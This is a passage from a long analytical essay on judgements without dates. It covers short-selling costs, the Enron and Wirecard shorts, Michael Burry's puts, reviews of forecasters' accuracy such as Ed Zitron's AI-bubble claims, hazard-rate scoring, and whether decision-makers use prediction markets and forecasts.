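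These investors made an average of 0.15% a month before fees, adjusted for the types of shares they held, and lost 0.02% a month after fees. In the version that Muravyev and colleagues (2025) published in the Journal of Finance, the profit before fees is 0.14%. One well-known anomaly is that shares whose prices move a lot independently of the market tend to do badly. Trading on this pattern earned 0.49% a month before fees and lost 0.03% a month after them.

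Nearly all the profit before fees came from the shares that investors would have shorted, especially those that were expensive to borrow. Shares with borrowing fees above 1% a year made up 12% of the sample, but without them the average profit was close to zero even before fees. The median fee was 0.38% a year, but one share in ten cost at least 3% a year to borrow, and one in a hundred cost at least 30%.

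A natural experiment suggests that obstacles to shorting help cause the overpricing. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2016) studied a programme in which US regulators relaxed short-selling rules for a randomly chosen group of shares. Profits from ten anomalies were 0.77 percentage points a month lower among these shares, and the whole difference came from the short side. When shorting becomes easier, short sellers seem to remove the overpricing they profit from.

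Not everyone agrees that fees consume all the profit. Quantpedia's *Do Short Selling Costs Affect the Profitability of Stock Anomalies* summarises a paper by Bekjarovski, who found that seven prominent anomalies remained large even among shares that were easy to short. Muravyev and colleagues say some earlier studies found profits partly because they used the fees that lenders receive, which are lower than what short sellers pay, or because they tested anomalies on the same years in which researchers had discovered them. Their figure is an average over many anomalies, so a short seller using an unusually strong one might still make money, but would also have to pay trading costs, which their figures leave out. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimate that since 2005 trading costs have reduced the average anomaly's profit to about 0.04% a month, before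 borrow fees.

An owner who expects a share to do badly can simply sell it, without paying a borrow fee. In the study by Muravyev and colleagues, the tenth of shares predicted to do worst returned an average of 0.80% a month, compared with between 0.95% and 1.00% for the eight groups predicted to do best. An owner who sold the worst group and bought any of these eight would have earned about 2% a year more, before trading costs.

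Muravyev and colleagues acknowledge that borrow fees don't explain why so many owners of expensive-to-borrow shares keep them. Some owners earn part of the fee by lending their shares. If the fee is 10% a year, short sellers borrow half of the available shares, and brokers keep 30% of the fee, the average lender receives 3.5% a year. That might justify keeping a slightly overpriced share, but not a share likely to lag the market by 25%.

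### Enron and Wirecard

Famous short sales show how a short position can succeed or fail, but not how often. People remember the short sellers who exposed a fraud and tend to forget those who bet against a sound company and lost. Even short sellers who were right about a fraud had very different results, depending on when they shorted the stock.

James Chanos, who ran the hedge fund Kynikos Associates, told a congressional committee in 2002 that he had begun shorting the energy company Enron in November 2000. He had noticed that Enron was earning only about 7% on its capital, probably less than the capital cost, but this assessment gave no date for a collapse. Enron's shares ended 2000 at about $83 and fell for most of 2001. Chanos added to his short position after Enron's chief executive resigned that August. On 28 November the shares closed at 61 cents, and Enron filed for bankruptcy four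 days later.

Chanos waited about a year, and for most of that time the price moved in his favour, which made the position easier to keep open.

Short sellers of Wirecard, a German payments company, had to wait much longer. In February 2016, a group using the name Zatarra published a report accusing the company of fraud. The shares fell sharply but recovered to about €41 by the end of the year. They reached about €93 at the end of 2017 and more than €190 in September 2018. In February 2019, the German financial regulator banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. In June 2020, the company admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

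Suppose someone had shorted 1,000 Wirecard shares at €41 at the end of 2016. When the price reached €190 in September 2018, he would have been losing €149,000 on a position that could earn at most €41,000. With a 130% collateral requirement, he would by then have had to put in €206,000 of his own money. If he had closed the position at that point, he would have lost €149,000 even though his judgement was correct but early. Someone who shorted 1,000 shares that month could have made more than €180,000 in less than two years.

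An owner who sold at €41 would have missed a large gain too, but she would have had nothing more to pay.

### Michael Burry's puts

Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, used puts in 2025 to bet against Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and the chipmaker Nvidia. A regulatory filing that November showed that his firm, Scion Asset Management, held puts on 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares at the end of September.

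Burry wrote on X that he had paid $1.84 per share, or $9.2 million in total, for the Palantir puts, which gave him the right to sell the shares at $50 each until January 2027. Some news reports had described the puts as a $912 million bet, but that was the value of the shares they covered, at about $182 each.

These puts were very different from a $912 million short position. If Palantir had fallen to $100 by January 2027, a short position in 5 million shares would have gained about $410 million, but the puts would have expired worthless. To make money at expiry, Burry needed the share to fall about 74%, to below $48.16. But he could lose no more than $9.2 million, and he would have made about $241 million if the share became worthless. If the only possible outcomes were a total collapse or the puts paying nothing, they were a good bet as long as the chance of a collapse by January 2027 was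 above 3.7%.

Burry didn't have to hold the puts until they expired, because he could sell them to another trader. A sale could be profitable after a much smaller fall than he needed at expiry, but the fall had to come sooner. Suppose someone buys a similar put for about $1.84, with the share at $182 and fifteen and a half months left. If the share drops to $110 after one month, a standard option-pricing formula values the put at about $4.60, two and a half times what she paid. If the same 40% drop comes after nine months, the put is worth only about $1.30, so she has lost money. This assumes that traders expect the same volatility throughout. A sudden fall often makes them expect more, which would raise the price of the put.

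According to Friedrich (2026), in *Palantir*, Palantir's shares lost 30% in June 2026, and Burry took profits on his bet. In August, Mark (2026), in *Michael Burry says Palantir stock is worth "under $1"*, reported that Burry had bought new Palantir puts that expire in March 2027. His valuation of less than $1 a share had no date attached, but the new puts gave him about seven more months for the price to fall.

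Burry continued to change his positions in the autumn. Nix (2026), in *Michael Burry verkauft Nvidia- und Palantir-Puts*, reported on 10 September that he had sold puts on Nvidia and Palantir. On 26 October, Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Is Shorting PLTR*, described him as still short Palantir, whose shares cost about 122 times its 2026 earnings. A month later, Mark (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Michael Burry Cuts Nvidia Puts by 75% Before Stock's 31% Rally*, that Burry had sold most of his Nvidia puts before the shares rose, which would have spared him a larger loss.

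His total profit depends on what he paid and received for each set of puts, so these reports aren't enough to tell whether he made money overall from his judgement of the two companies. They do show that he kept adjusting his timing. He had more freedom to do this than most fund managers because he had told his clients in late 2025 that he would return their money, so they could no longer force him out of a position by withdrawing it.

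### The same judgement used in three ways

The results for distressed companies let us compare selling, shorting and buying puts. Suppose a share trades at $10 and behaves like those in the riskiest 1%. Over a year in which the market stays flat, the share falls 16% on average, to $8.40. Its yearly volatility is 94%, the average that Campbell and colleagues found for this group. Other traders don't expect the fall, so they price a one-year put with the standard formula, which includes the borrow fee but no expected loss. With interest rates at zero, the average gains are as follows.

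| Yearly borrow fee | Selling a share | Shorting a share | Buying a put at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0.56 |
| 10% | $1.60 | $0.68 | $0.24 |
| 20% | $1.60 | −$0.24 | −$0.08 |

The seller gains by avoiding a loss, and the borrow fee doesn't affect that gain unless she could have lent out her share. The short seller does as well as the seller only when borrowing is free, and he must be able to meet margin calls on a very volatile share. The put buyer gains less on average because she pays for protection against a rise in the price. With no borrow fee, the put costs $3.62, so she profits only if the share ends the year below $6.38.

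A delay also affects the three differently. Suppose the borrow fee is 10% and the share neither gains nor loses on average for a year before the decline begins. The seller still avoids a loss of $1.60. The short seller pays about $1 more in fees, which turns his average gain of $0.68 into a loss of $0.32. The put buyer's first put expires before the decline, and if she buys another at the new market price, she loses about $0.08 on average over the two years.

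## Can a judgement without a date be held to account?

Someone who had shorted Wirecard at €41 had judged the company correctly but was losing heavily in September 2018. A short seller who had misjudged a sound company could have had the same losses, and both could have told their clients that they were just early. An undated judgement is of little use unless people can tell these cases apart without waiting to see whether the company fails.

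### "Early, not wrong"

Critics object that nothing can refute an undated claim. If an analyst says that a retailer will fail but doesn't say when, its survival for another twenty years doesn't contradict her. Most companies eventually disappear, so she could say the same about any retailer and probably be right.

Defenders of undated judgements reply that demanding a date throws away sound knowledge. An engineer who finds deep cracks in a bridge knows something important even if she can't say when it will collapse. Taleb states this defence best. He recommends looking for events that are certain to happen at an uncertain time, such as the breaking of something fragile, instead of choosing a period and guessing what will happen in it. Someone can examine a fragile object and see why it will break, whereas countless things might happen next week.

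A critic can answer that "the stock market will crash one day" is a safe forecast but a useless one, like "there will be a riot in a big city". People already have a reason to arrange their finances so that a crash wouldn't ruin them, because everyone knows that markets sometimes crash. A warning adds something only if it distinguishes between cases, for example by identifying which bridges need repair. Taleb's advice is therefore good only when a judge can say which things are unusually fragile.

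### Luu's review of the futurists

In 2022, Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the predictions of well-known futurists. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people for their records, and looked for predictions old enough to judge.

Luu could give only three of the eight an accuracy rate. Patrick Dixon got 10% of his predictions right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Of the other five, two had made predictions that were mostly too vague to score, two had written mostly about the distant future, and Luu found too few predictions by the fifth, Buckminster Fuller.

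Luu then added some people he remembered as good predictors. He couldn't score Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft because their timing was too vague, but he thought their vision of the future was uncannily accurate. This only weakly supports the defenders of undated judgements. As Luu acknowledges, choosing people from memory can introduce bias, and people are more likely to remember a vision that came true.

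Supporters of Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy. They count 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu got his figure of 7% by checking a Wikipedia list cited in an article that repeated the 86% claim. Counting the 12 late predictions as correct adds only eight percentage points, so it explains little of the gap between the two figures.

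One of Kurzweil's predictions shows how a forecast's date can slip. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, eighteen years later than his original date. Readers could have found a problem with the forecast without waiting for that date, because Kurzweil had started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually. Luu gives the actual figures as 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

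### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), Luu examined the predictions of Zitron, a writer who has argued for years that the AI industry is a bubble. Luu had seen a Reddit user's list of Zitron's failed predictions and suspected it might be biased. He asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favour correct or incorrect predictions, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped claims that ChatGPT had misread and claims that nothing could refute.

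*Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the review. The table compares some of the claims Luu discusses with what happened.

| Zitron's claim | What happened | Could he just be early? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2024 and 22% in 2025 | Not about its condition in 2024 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini AI by the end of the year is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million | No |
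| Cursor, a maker of coding software, could not plausibly sell for $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion | No |
| AI models in January 2026 are basically the same as a year earlier | They had improved greatly | No |
| The AI bubble will burst by the middle of 2026 | It did not | Yes |

Luu rejects the defence that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, because Zitron's reasons were wrong in 2024. Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's user numbers, apparently from an outside tracking firm, but Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. He also said that Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow, but revenue and profits were growing at all three.

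The defence is even weaker for claims about what AI models can do. A friend of Luu's noticed many people answering criticism of these claims with "Zitron isn't wrong, he's just early!" But a statement that models didn't improve last year is about the past, so it can't come true later.

Luu's review is good evidence that these claims were false, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate. He worked alone, relied on ChatGPT to find the claims and expected his post to contain mistakes. He also thinks Zitron would have a very poor Brier score, but Zitron rarely gave probabilities, so Luu inferred them from Zitron's language and put some at 99.9999% or higher. A reader who treats the same language as exaggeration would calculate a better score, though the claims would still be false.

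### Collapse or raise more money

The Reddit list included a prediction that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu left it out because Zitron had said that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (2024), Zitron wrote that he thought OpenAI couldn't last more than a few years without technological breakthroughs and "financial wizardry", but that he was not saying it would "for sure collapse".

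OpenAI raised the money, so the claim was not false. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, Zitron later described the $6.6 billion round, then the largest ever backed by venture capital, as something he had predicted. Luu objects that the claim contained almost no information, because OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, and a company in that position must find more money or close. Luu would have given the claim a probability of at least 99.9%.

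Including many such claims would also make a forecaster's average score meaningless. Someone who makes ten predictions at 99% and gets them all wrong has a Brier score of 0.98. If he adds 990 near-certainties at 99.9% and they all come true, his score falls to 0.01, although he is no better at predicting anything uncertain.

Luu was right to leave out the either-or claim, but a fair reviewer could score a more specific part of it. If Zitron said in advance that OpenAI would need a record amount, he should get credit for that.

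The economic writer Sebastian Mallaby made a claim about OpenAI that is easier to check because it has a deadline. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI could go bankrupt in the next 18 months* (2026), he bet that OpenAI would run out of money over the next 18 months, which end in July 2027. His reasons resemble Zitron's. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI could run out of money in months, financial expert warns* (2026) summarises them as a business model that may not survive the cost of winning. But if OpenAI raises more money, that won't count as a success for Mallaby.

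### Zitron's answer

Zitron does not appear to have replied to Luu directly, but he has responded to the general criticism. In *Premium*, a newsletter of 20 November, Zitron (2026) complains that people who call a bubble early hear that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He sees this as pressure to give up and accept whatever the rich and powerful are doing. He says the bubble's supporters are no more precise, because they predict that there "will be winners" without explaining who, how or when. He concedes that the bubble hasn't burst, but says it is clearly on its way to bursting. He still believes that people have overstated AI's abilities and financial returns.

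He has a point about his opponents, since "there will be winners" is as hard to refute as "it will collapse". But this doesn't make his own claims more accurate. When Vanity Fair asked him about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's critical article *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* In the same interview, he estimated that language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry "when you remove all of the insane financialization". That condition makes the estimate hard to test, because he could dismiss any higher revenue figure as a product of the financing.

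Luu also quotes an earlier remark in which Zitron stood by a prediction but said it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time". Zitron thought it would be more useful to describe what the bubble bursting would look like. Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated claims after that, and suspects this was because his predictions had failed. Describing the event is a sensible first step, because nobody can score a prediction about a bubble without agreeing on what counts as bursting. But without a date, readers have no point at which they can conclude that the prediction was wrong.

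### Scoring a claim as time passes

An analyst who can't name a date can still state a hazard rate, which produces predictions that anyone can score. Under the earlier hazard model, a rate of 20% a year for a retailer implies an 18% chance that it fails within one year, 63% within five years and 86% within ten. If a rival analyst gives the same retailer a rate of 5% a year, the chances are 5%, 22% and 39%.

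The log score also lets an evaluator keep a running total of penalties. With natural logarithms, each year the retailer survives adds 0.20 to the first analyst's penalty and 0.05 to her rival's. The year it fails adds 1.71 to hers and 3.02 to the rival's, because the rival had given failure a lower probability.

| Retailer fails in year | Penalty at 20% a year | Penalty at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
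| 1 | 1.71 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 3.17 |
| 9 | 3.31 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| 15 | 4.51 | 3.72 |

The first analyst scores better than her rival if the retailer fails within nine years, and worse if it lasts longer. If it fails in year fifteen, she can still say that she was early, but she will score worse than someone who said there was no hurry.

The risk of failure can vary from year to year. If the retailer has a large loan to repay in two years, the analyst might give it a 10% chance of failing in the first year, 40% in the second, 20% in the third, and 30% of failing later or never. If the retailer then survived the second year, that would count heavily against her forecast. She has to publish these figures in advance, or she could say afterwards that the dangerous year was still to come.

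### What five quiet years should change

A forecaster should also revise her own belief as the quiet years pass. Suppose she starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the retailer's hazard rate is 20% a year and that it is 5%. The chance of surviving five years is e^(−0.2 × 5), or 37%, at the higher rate and e^(−0.05 × 5), or 78%, at the lower one. If the retailer survives, the probability that the higher rate is correct becomes

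(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.78) = 0.32

She should therefore lower her belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 32%, which reduces her estimate of the chance that the retailer will fail in the coming year from 11.5% to 9.1%. She would be wrong to think that the failure must be closer because it is overdue.

Five quiet years are fairly weak evidence, though. If she started out 90% sure of the higher rate, she should still be 81% sure of it, and it would take almost fifteen quiet years to bring her down to 50%. Quiet years are stronger evidence against a claim that failure is very near. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* dates Zitron's first case for an AI bubble to March 2024. A reader who gave even odds that month to hazard rates of 50% and 10% a year should have lowered the probability of the higher rate to about 26% by late November 2026 if the bubble had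 not burst.

An honest forecaster may even have to move her expected date back by more than a year per year. At the start, the average wait for the retailer's failure is 12.5 years, halfway between the 5 years implied by the higher rate and the 20 years implied by the lower one. After five years without a failure, the average remaining wait is 15.2 years, so the expected date has moved back by 7.7 years. Kurzweil's moving date is therefore not a fault in itself. But each delay should have made him less confident in the theory behind the forecast, and Luu found that he kept using the same method.

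New evidence can outweigh the years in which a predicted failure didn't happen. In *what happens if openai dies* (2026), Zitron wrote that his concerns about OpenAI's survival had "only grown more pressing in the last few years". The company's survival during those years can't be the reason, but he also mentioned that two senior executives had left in the same week. Whether their departures justify more concern depends on how often executives leave companies that are doing well.

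### Checking an assessment today

Some facts about the present should differ depending on whether an assessment is true. Suppose suppliers are demanding cash from 60% of retailers in serious trouble and from 10% of the others. If an analyst calls a retailer seriously troubled and its suppliers are demanding cash, the odds that she is right become six times as high. If they are still giving it credit, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The five quiet years in the previous example multiplied the odds by 0.47, so learning from the suppliers today that they still give credit could be about as informative as waiting those five years.

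The fact must be one that the two sides predict differently. OpenAI's fundraising doesn't qualify because the company's supporters also expected it. A reader whom Tsai quotes in Zitron's defence makes a better prediction, that companies using AI heavily for coding will move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download. Someone could check this by tracking how much these companies spend on each kind of model, long before OpenAI either fails or becomes profitable.

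When an analyst judges many similar companies, an evaluator can check her judgements as a group. Suppose she calls 40 retailers seriously troubled. Over the next three years, 16 fail, after an average of 18 months, and 24 survive. The failed companies contributed 24 years of observation and the survivors 72, so the estimated hazard rate is 16/96, or about 17% a year. If other retailers fail at 3% a year, she can clearly recognise trouble, even though she never gave a date. Campbell and colleagues compared safe and risky companies in much the same way.

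The evaluator has to include the companies that survived. Otherwise a forecaster who predicted that every company would fail would look accurate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The economist Paul Samuelson was joking about such false alarms when he said that Wall Street indexes had predicted nine out of the last five recessions. The evaluator also has to allow for failures with a common cause. If all 16 retailers failed in one recession, they are much weaker evidence than 16 separate failures. For a single event such as the end of an AI boom, there may be no comparable group at all.

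Someone who cannot date a judgement can at least write down in advance what would change her mind. An analyst who does not know when the retailer would fail might say that she will withdraw her assessment if the company refinances its loan and its sales grow for two years in a row. A shareholder who sold on her advice will then know when to reconsider.

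## Do decision-makers use the forecasts they are given?

Even a forecast with a date and a probability helps only if somebody acts on it. Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) quotes Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock's complaint that companies and governments spend "staggering amounts of money" on forecasts but little or nothing on analysing their accuracy.

But more accurate forecasts might not help these organisations. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The forecasting group Samotsvety concluded in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) that such markets normally have a negligible impact if they don't change decisions, however accurate they are.

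### The 2026 dispute over funding

Much of the money for public forecasting has come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where it will do the most good. One of its main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

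In late April, Marcus, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the play-money prediction site Manifold, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He saw little evidence that forecasting had led to better decisions. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argued that results should be visible by now. Other charities can point to hens living outside cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved from malaria.

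Marcus thinks forecasting's supporters, like cryptocurrency's, started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. He also thinks people keep forecasting because it is fun and feels productive, for example when they correct a market from 57% to 53%.

A writer signing as Ben replied within days in *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*. He put Coefficient Giving's spending at about $50 million over nearly a decade. Marcus was counting the whole movement, so both figures could be right. Ben said that tens of thousands of people get information from Metaculus and Manifold every day, and he compared funding these platforms with funding Wikipedia instead of hiring teams of encyclopedia writers. But he agreed that spending tens of millions more would probably not bring a great return. The number of daily users is evidence that people want forecasts,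 but many of those users may have no decision to make.

Rosenberg (2026), the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), also replied, in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, after declaring his interest. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't publish the details. He admitted that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream I've long had for it". He thought it should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure.

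Marcus answered that measuring FRI's effect on decisions is hard but not impossible, since FRI could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. Rosenberg commented on the essay's EA Forum copy that FRI had shared its case studies mainly with its funders. That may be enough for the funders, but people who haven't seen the case studies have little reason to change their minds.

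Some defenders of forecasting think it is unfair to ask which decision a forecast changed, because research and essays can rarely be tied to a particular decision either. A reader changes her mind about a subject, and the new belief later influences many choices, along with other things she has learned. This is a fair description of how people decide, but the same argument could be used to defend forecasts that had no effect. The defense is stronger when it names the choices that a belief affects. Rosenberg, for example, says that forecasts of AI progress influence people's choice of career, though he doesn't show that they chose better careers.

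### Why accurate forecasts go unused

A former adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs forecasting workshops for officials, thinks forecasters spend too much effort on precise answers to questions that nobody in government asked. Officials often don't know which risks to look at. Staff may also send back a briefing as too technical if it contains a raw percentage, so even a relevant forecast may not reach a minister. The adviser finds numbers most useful for exposing disagreement, for example when two people in a meeting discover that their probabilities are 40 percentage points apart.

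One company has run internal prediction markets for more than 150 clients since 2006. Its founder says the clients that left did so because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on an unwelcome forecast could require a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control.

The founder says that access to governments is also expensive. A forecasting company needs former senior officials to introduce it to the people with budgets, and a contract can then take months. These obstacles help explain why large grants have had few visible effects, but they don't make the grants a better use of money. A funder should count the cost of getting a forecast used as well as the cost of producing it. The adviser and the founder both sell forecasting services, so they have an interest in blaming something other than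 the forecasts.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, noted that businesses and policymakers had been slow to use prediction markets in decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes Gleangen, an internal prediction market that Google employees started in 2020. The employees who spoke to the blog had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to it when making decisions.

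Official economic forecasts in the UK have regular, well-documented uses. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) says that one of the Office's main jobs is to produce the government's official economic and fiscal forecasts twice a year. *Learning from forecast errors* (2026), a Bank of England paper, says that the Bank's quarterly forecasts have been an input to its monetary policy decisions since 1997. These cases don't show how much the forecasts improved the decisions, because nobody knows what the Bank's committee would have decided without them.

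### Who uses prediction markets?

The most detailed evidence on public prediction markets comes from a 2026 article in Asterisk by Dan Schwarz, who set up Google's current internal market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus. The article covers Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money. Schwarz began with about 194,000 markets, most of them from January 2024 to March 2026, and removed categories he considered never useful, such as sports. He ended up with 6,797 that might help somebody if they were accurate and had the right audience. The table shows the four largest groups. The medians for policy and news are from 2025.

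| Possible use | Markets | Total traded | Median traded per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Following policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 |

Schwarz thinks risk monitoring is the only use for which supply roughly matches demand. The markets include 199 on military conflicts that settle daily or weekly, so readers can follow an escalation almost as it happens. He names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war, and notes that news organisations increasingly quote the odds. This is good evidence that people read the forecasts, but he doesn't describe any trader or shipping company that changed its plans.

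He also found that the markets help people follow known risks but not discover new ones, because a story must already be prominent to attract enough bettors. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 averaged only $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 a week before the Omicron variant hit, and they did. No hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted the forecasts. Schwarz writes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact".

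### Decisions that a forecast changed

Schwarz gives one of the clearest examples of a forecast changing a decision. In February 2020 he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. However, the only evidence is his own account of one success.

Marcus asked his readers for concrete cases, and one replied that he had used markets on nuclear war to decide on emergency supplies and to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California. This is a good use of a probability because the reader decided in advance what number would make him act. But no nuclear attack has tested the plan, and Marcus said the example didn't change his mind.

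Another reader pointed out that such markets may understate the danger, since a bettor who correctly predicts a nuclear war may not benefit from the winnings. If a quarter of such wars would make money worthless, a market price of 3% would imply a true chance of about 4%. Anyone whose threshold for acting is between 3% and 4% would need to make this correction.

The best public example involving an institution is a tournament in which FRI asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, but progress on these tests had little bearing on their disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg says these results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and its announcement cites the tournament. The citation makes some influence likely, but Coefficient Giving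 also funds FRI, so it was unusually receptive. Influence on the funder would not show that the new tests were worth their cost.

A forecast can also make a decision worse. A reader of Rosenberg's comment thought the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI far too low, at 1%, and suspected that FRI's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

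A randomised trial that gave forecasts to some decision-makers and not to others would be much stronger evidence than any of these cases. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, wrote in the EA Forum discussion that she didn't know of any such trials but was working on one. She also expected the vast majority of organisations interested in forecasting to do nothing substantive with it.

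### Choosing a question

A decision-maker who wants a forecast to affect her decision can start with the decision. She lists her options and works out the probability at which she would switch from one to another. Then she asks whether a forecast could plausibly move her estimate past that probability, how much she would gain by switching, and whether it would arrive in time.

*Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, recommends having at least two plans that one really believes in. Someone with only one plan may predict that it will go fairly well and carry on, without asking whether another plan would go better. The essay calls a fact that would change someone's plans a *crux*.

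The author applied this method before running a workshop on planning. A colleague proposed predicting whether, six months later, any participant would have set a ten-minute timer to think of strategies for a problem. The author expected the first workshop to have many faults, so the answer would not have affected the decision to continue. Whether people would pay enough to support future workshops mattered more, so the feedback form asked how much participants would pay. The colleague thought money would be easy to find and worried more about whether the techniques worked, so the best question was different for each of them. The author admits that they can't yet clearly demonstrate the method's value.

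### Ninety days' credit

Suppose a supplier receives an order from a troubled shop that wants 90 days to pay. The goods cost him $10,000, and he would charge $11,000, so he makes $1,000 if the shop pays and loses $10,000 if it defaults. He can't buy insurance, so he must either give credit or refuse the order.

Let *p* be the chance that the shop defaults within the 90 days. His average profit from giving credit is

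(1 − *p*) × $1,000 − *p* × $10,000 = $1,000 − *p* × $11,000

Refusing earns him nothing, so he should give credit only if this is above zero. The threshold is his margin divided by his margin plus his loss:

$1,000 / ($1,000 + $10,000) = 9.1%

The cost-loss rule applies here too. Refusing costs him the $1,000 he could have made, but it prevents a result $11,000 worse than being paid. If his margin were 10% of the selling price instead of 10% of his costs, the threshold would be exactly 10%.

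Suppose an analyst correctly tells him that the shop has a 60% chance of failing within five years. The chance that it fails in the next 90 days depends on how that risk is spread over the five years.

| The shop's situation | Chance of failing within five years | Chance of default within 90 days | Average profit from giving credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has just refinanced its debts | 60% | 1% | $890 |
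| Its risk is the same every day | 60% | 4.4% | $516 |
| It must repay a large loan in two months | 60% | 20% | −$1,200 |

The supplier should give credit in the first two situations and refuse in the third, although the analyst's forecast is the same in all three. If the risk were the same every day, he should refuse only if the shop's chance of failing within five years were above about 86%. A low five-year figure would be more useful, because if the shop had only a 5% chance of failing within five years, its chance of failing in the next 90 days couldn't be higher than 5%.

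His threshold also depends on whether he has thought of all his options. Suppose he could ask for cash, with an even chance that the shop agrees. Asking for cash is then worth $500 on average. Giving credit is better only if the chance of default is below 4.5%, half the original threshold.

A forecast's value also depends on the size of the order and when the forecast arrives. Suppose the seller can only give credit or refuse, and would give credit because he puts the chance of default at 5%. A credit analyst offers him a calibrated 90-day forecast, and he thinks there is a five-in-six chance she will say 2% and a one-in-six chance she will say 20%. At 20% he would refuse and avoid an average loss of $1,200, so her forecast is worth one-sixth of that, or $200. For an order a tenth of the size, it would be worth only $20, which might not cover her fee. It would be worthless if it arrived after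 he had shipped the goods.

Writing down the threshold before seeing the forecast also makes the forecast harder to ignore. A sales manager who has agreed to refuse credit when the forecast is above 9% would have to explain why he was giving it when the forecast was 20%.

### Conditional questions

A *conditional question* asks how likely something is if something else happens. A decision-maker often needs the answer for each of her options. Rosenberg says the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers are often those of a policy's effects, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

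An existing debt can reverse the supplier's choice. Suppose the shop already owes him $20,000 for goods. If he gives it more credit, it has a 12% chance of failing before it pays him anything. If he refuses, the shop will have less to sell, and the chance rises to 20%. The new order loses him $320 on average, because 12% is above his threshold. But refusing adds 8 percentage points to the risk on the old debt, which costs him $1,600 on average, so he should give the credit.

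Past results can give misleading answers to conditional questions. If suppliers mostly give credit to shops they privately know to be sound, those shops will default less often than others, even if the credit does nothing to keep them in business. A supplier needs to know whether his own credit would help keep a shop in business. Rosenberg says prediction markets have no good way to collect forecasts of cause and effect. Schwarz adds that Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

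Forecasters also use conditional questions to find early signs of a distant event. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from FRI, tested this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. Questions scored higher the more their answers were expected to change these forecasters' estimates of extinction, so a question about an event that was almost certain not to happen scored low even if the event would change those estimates a lot.

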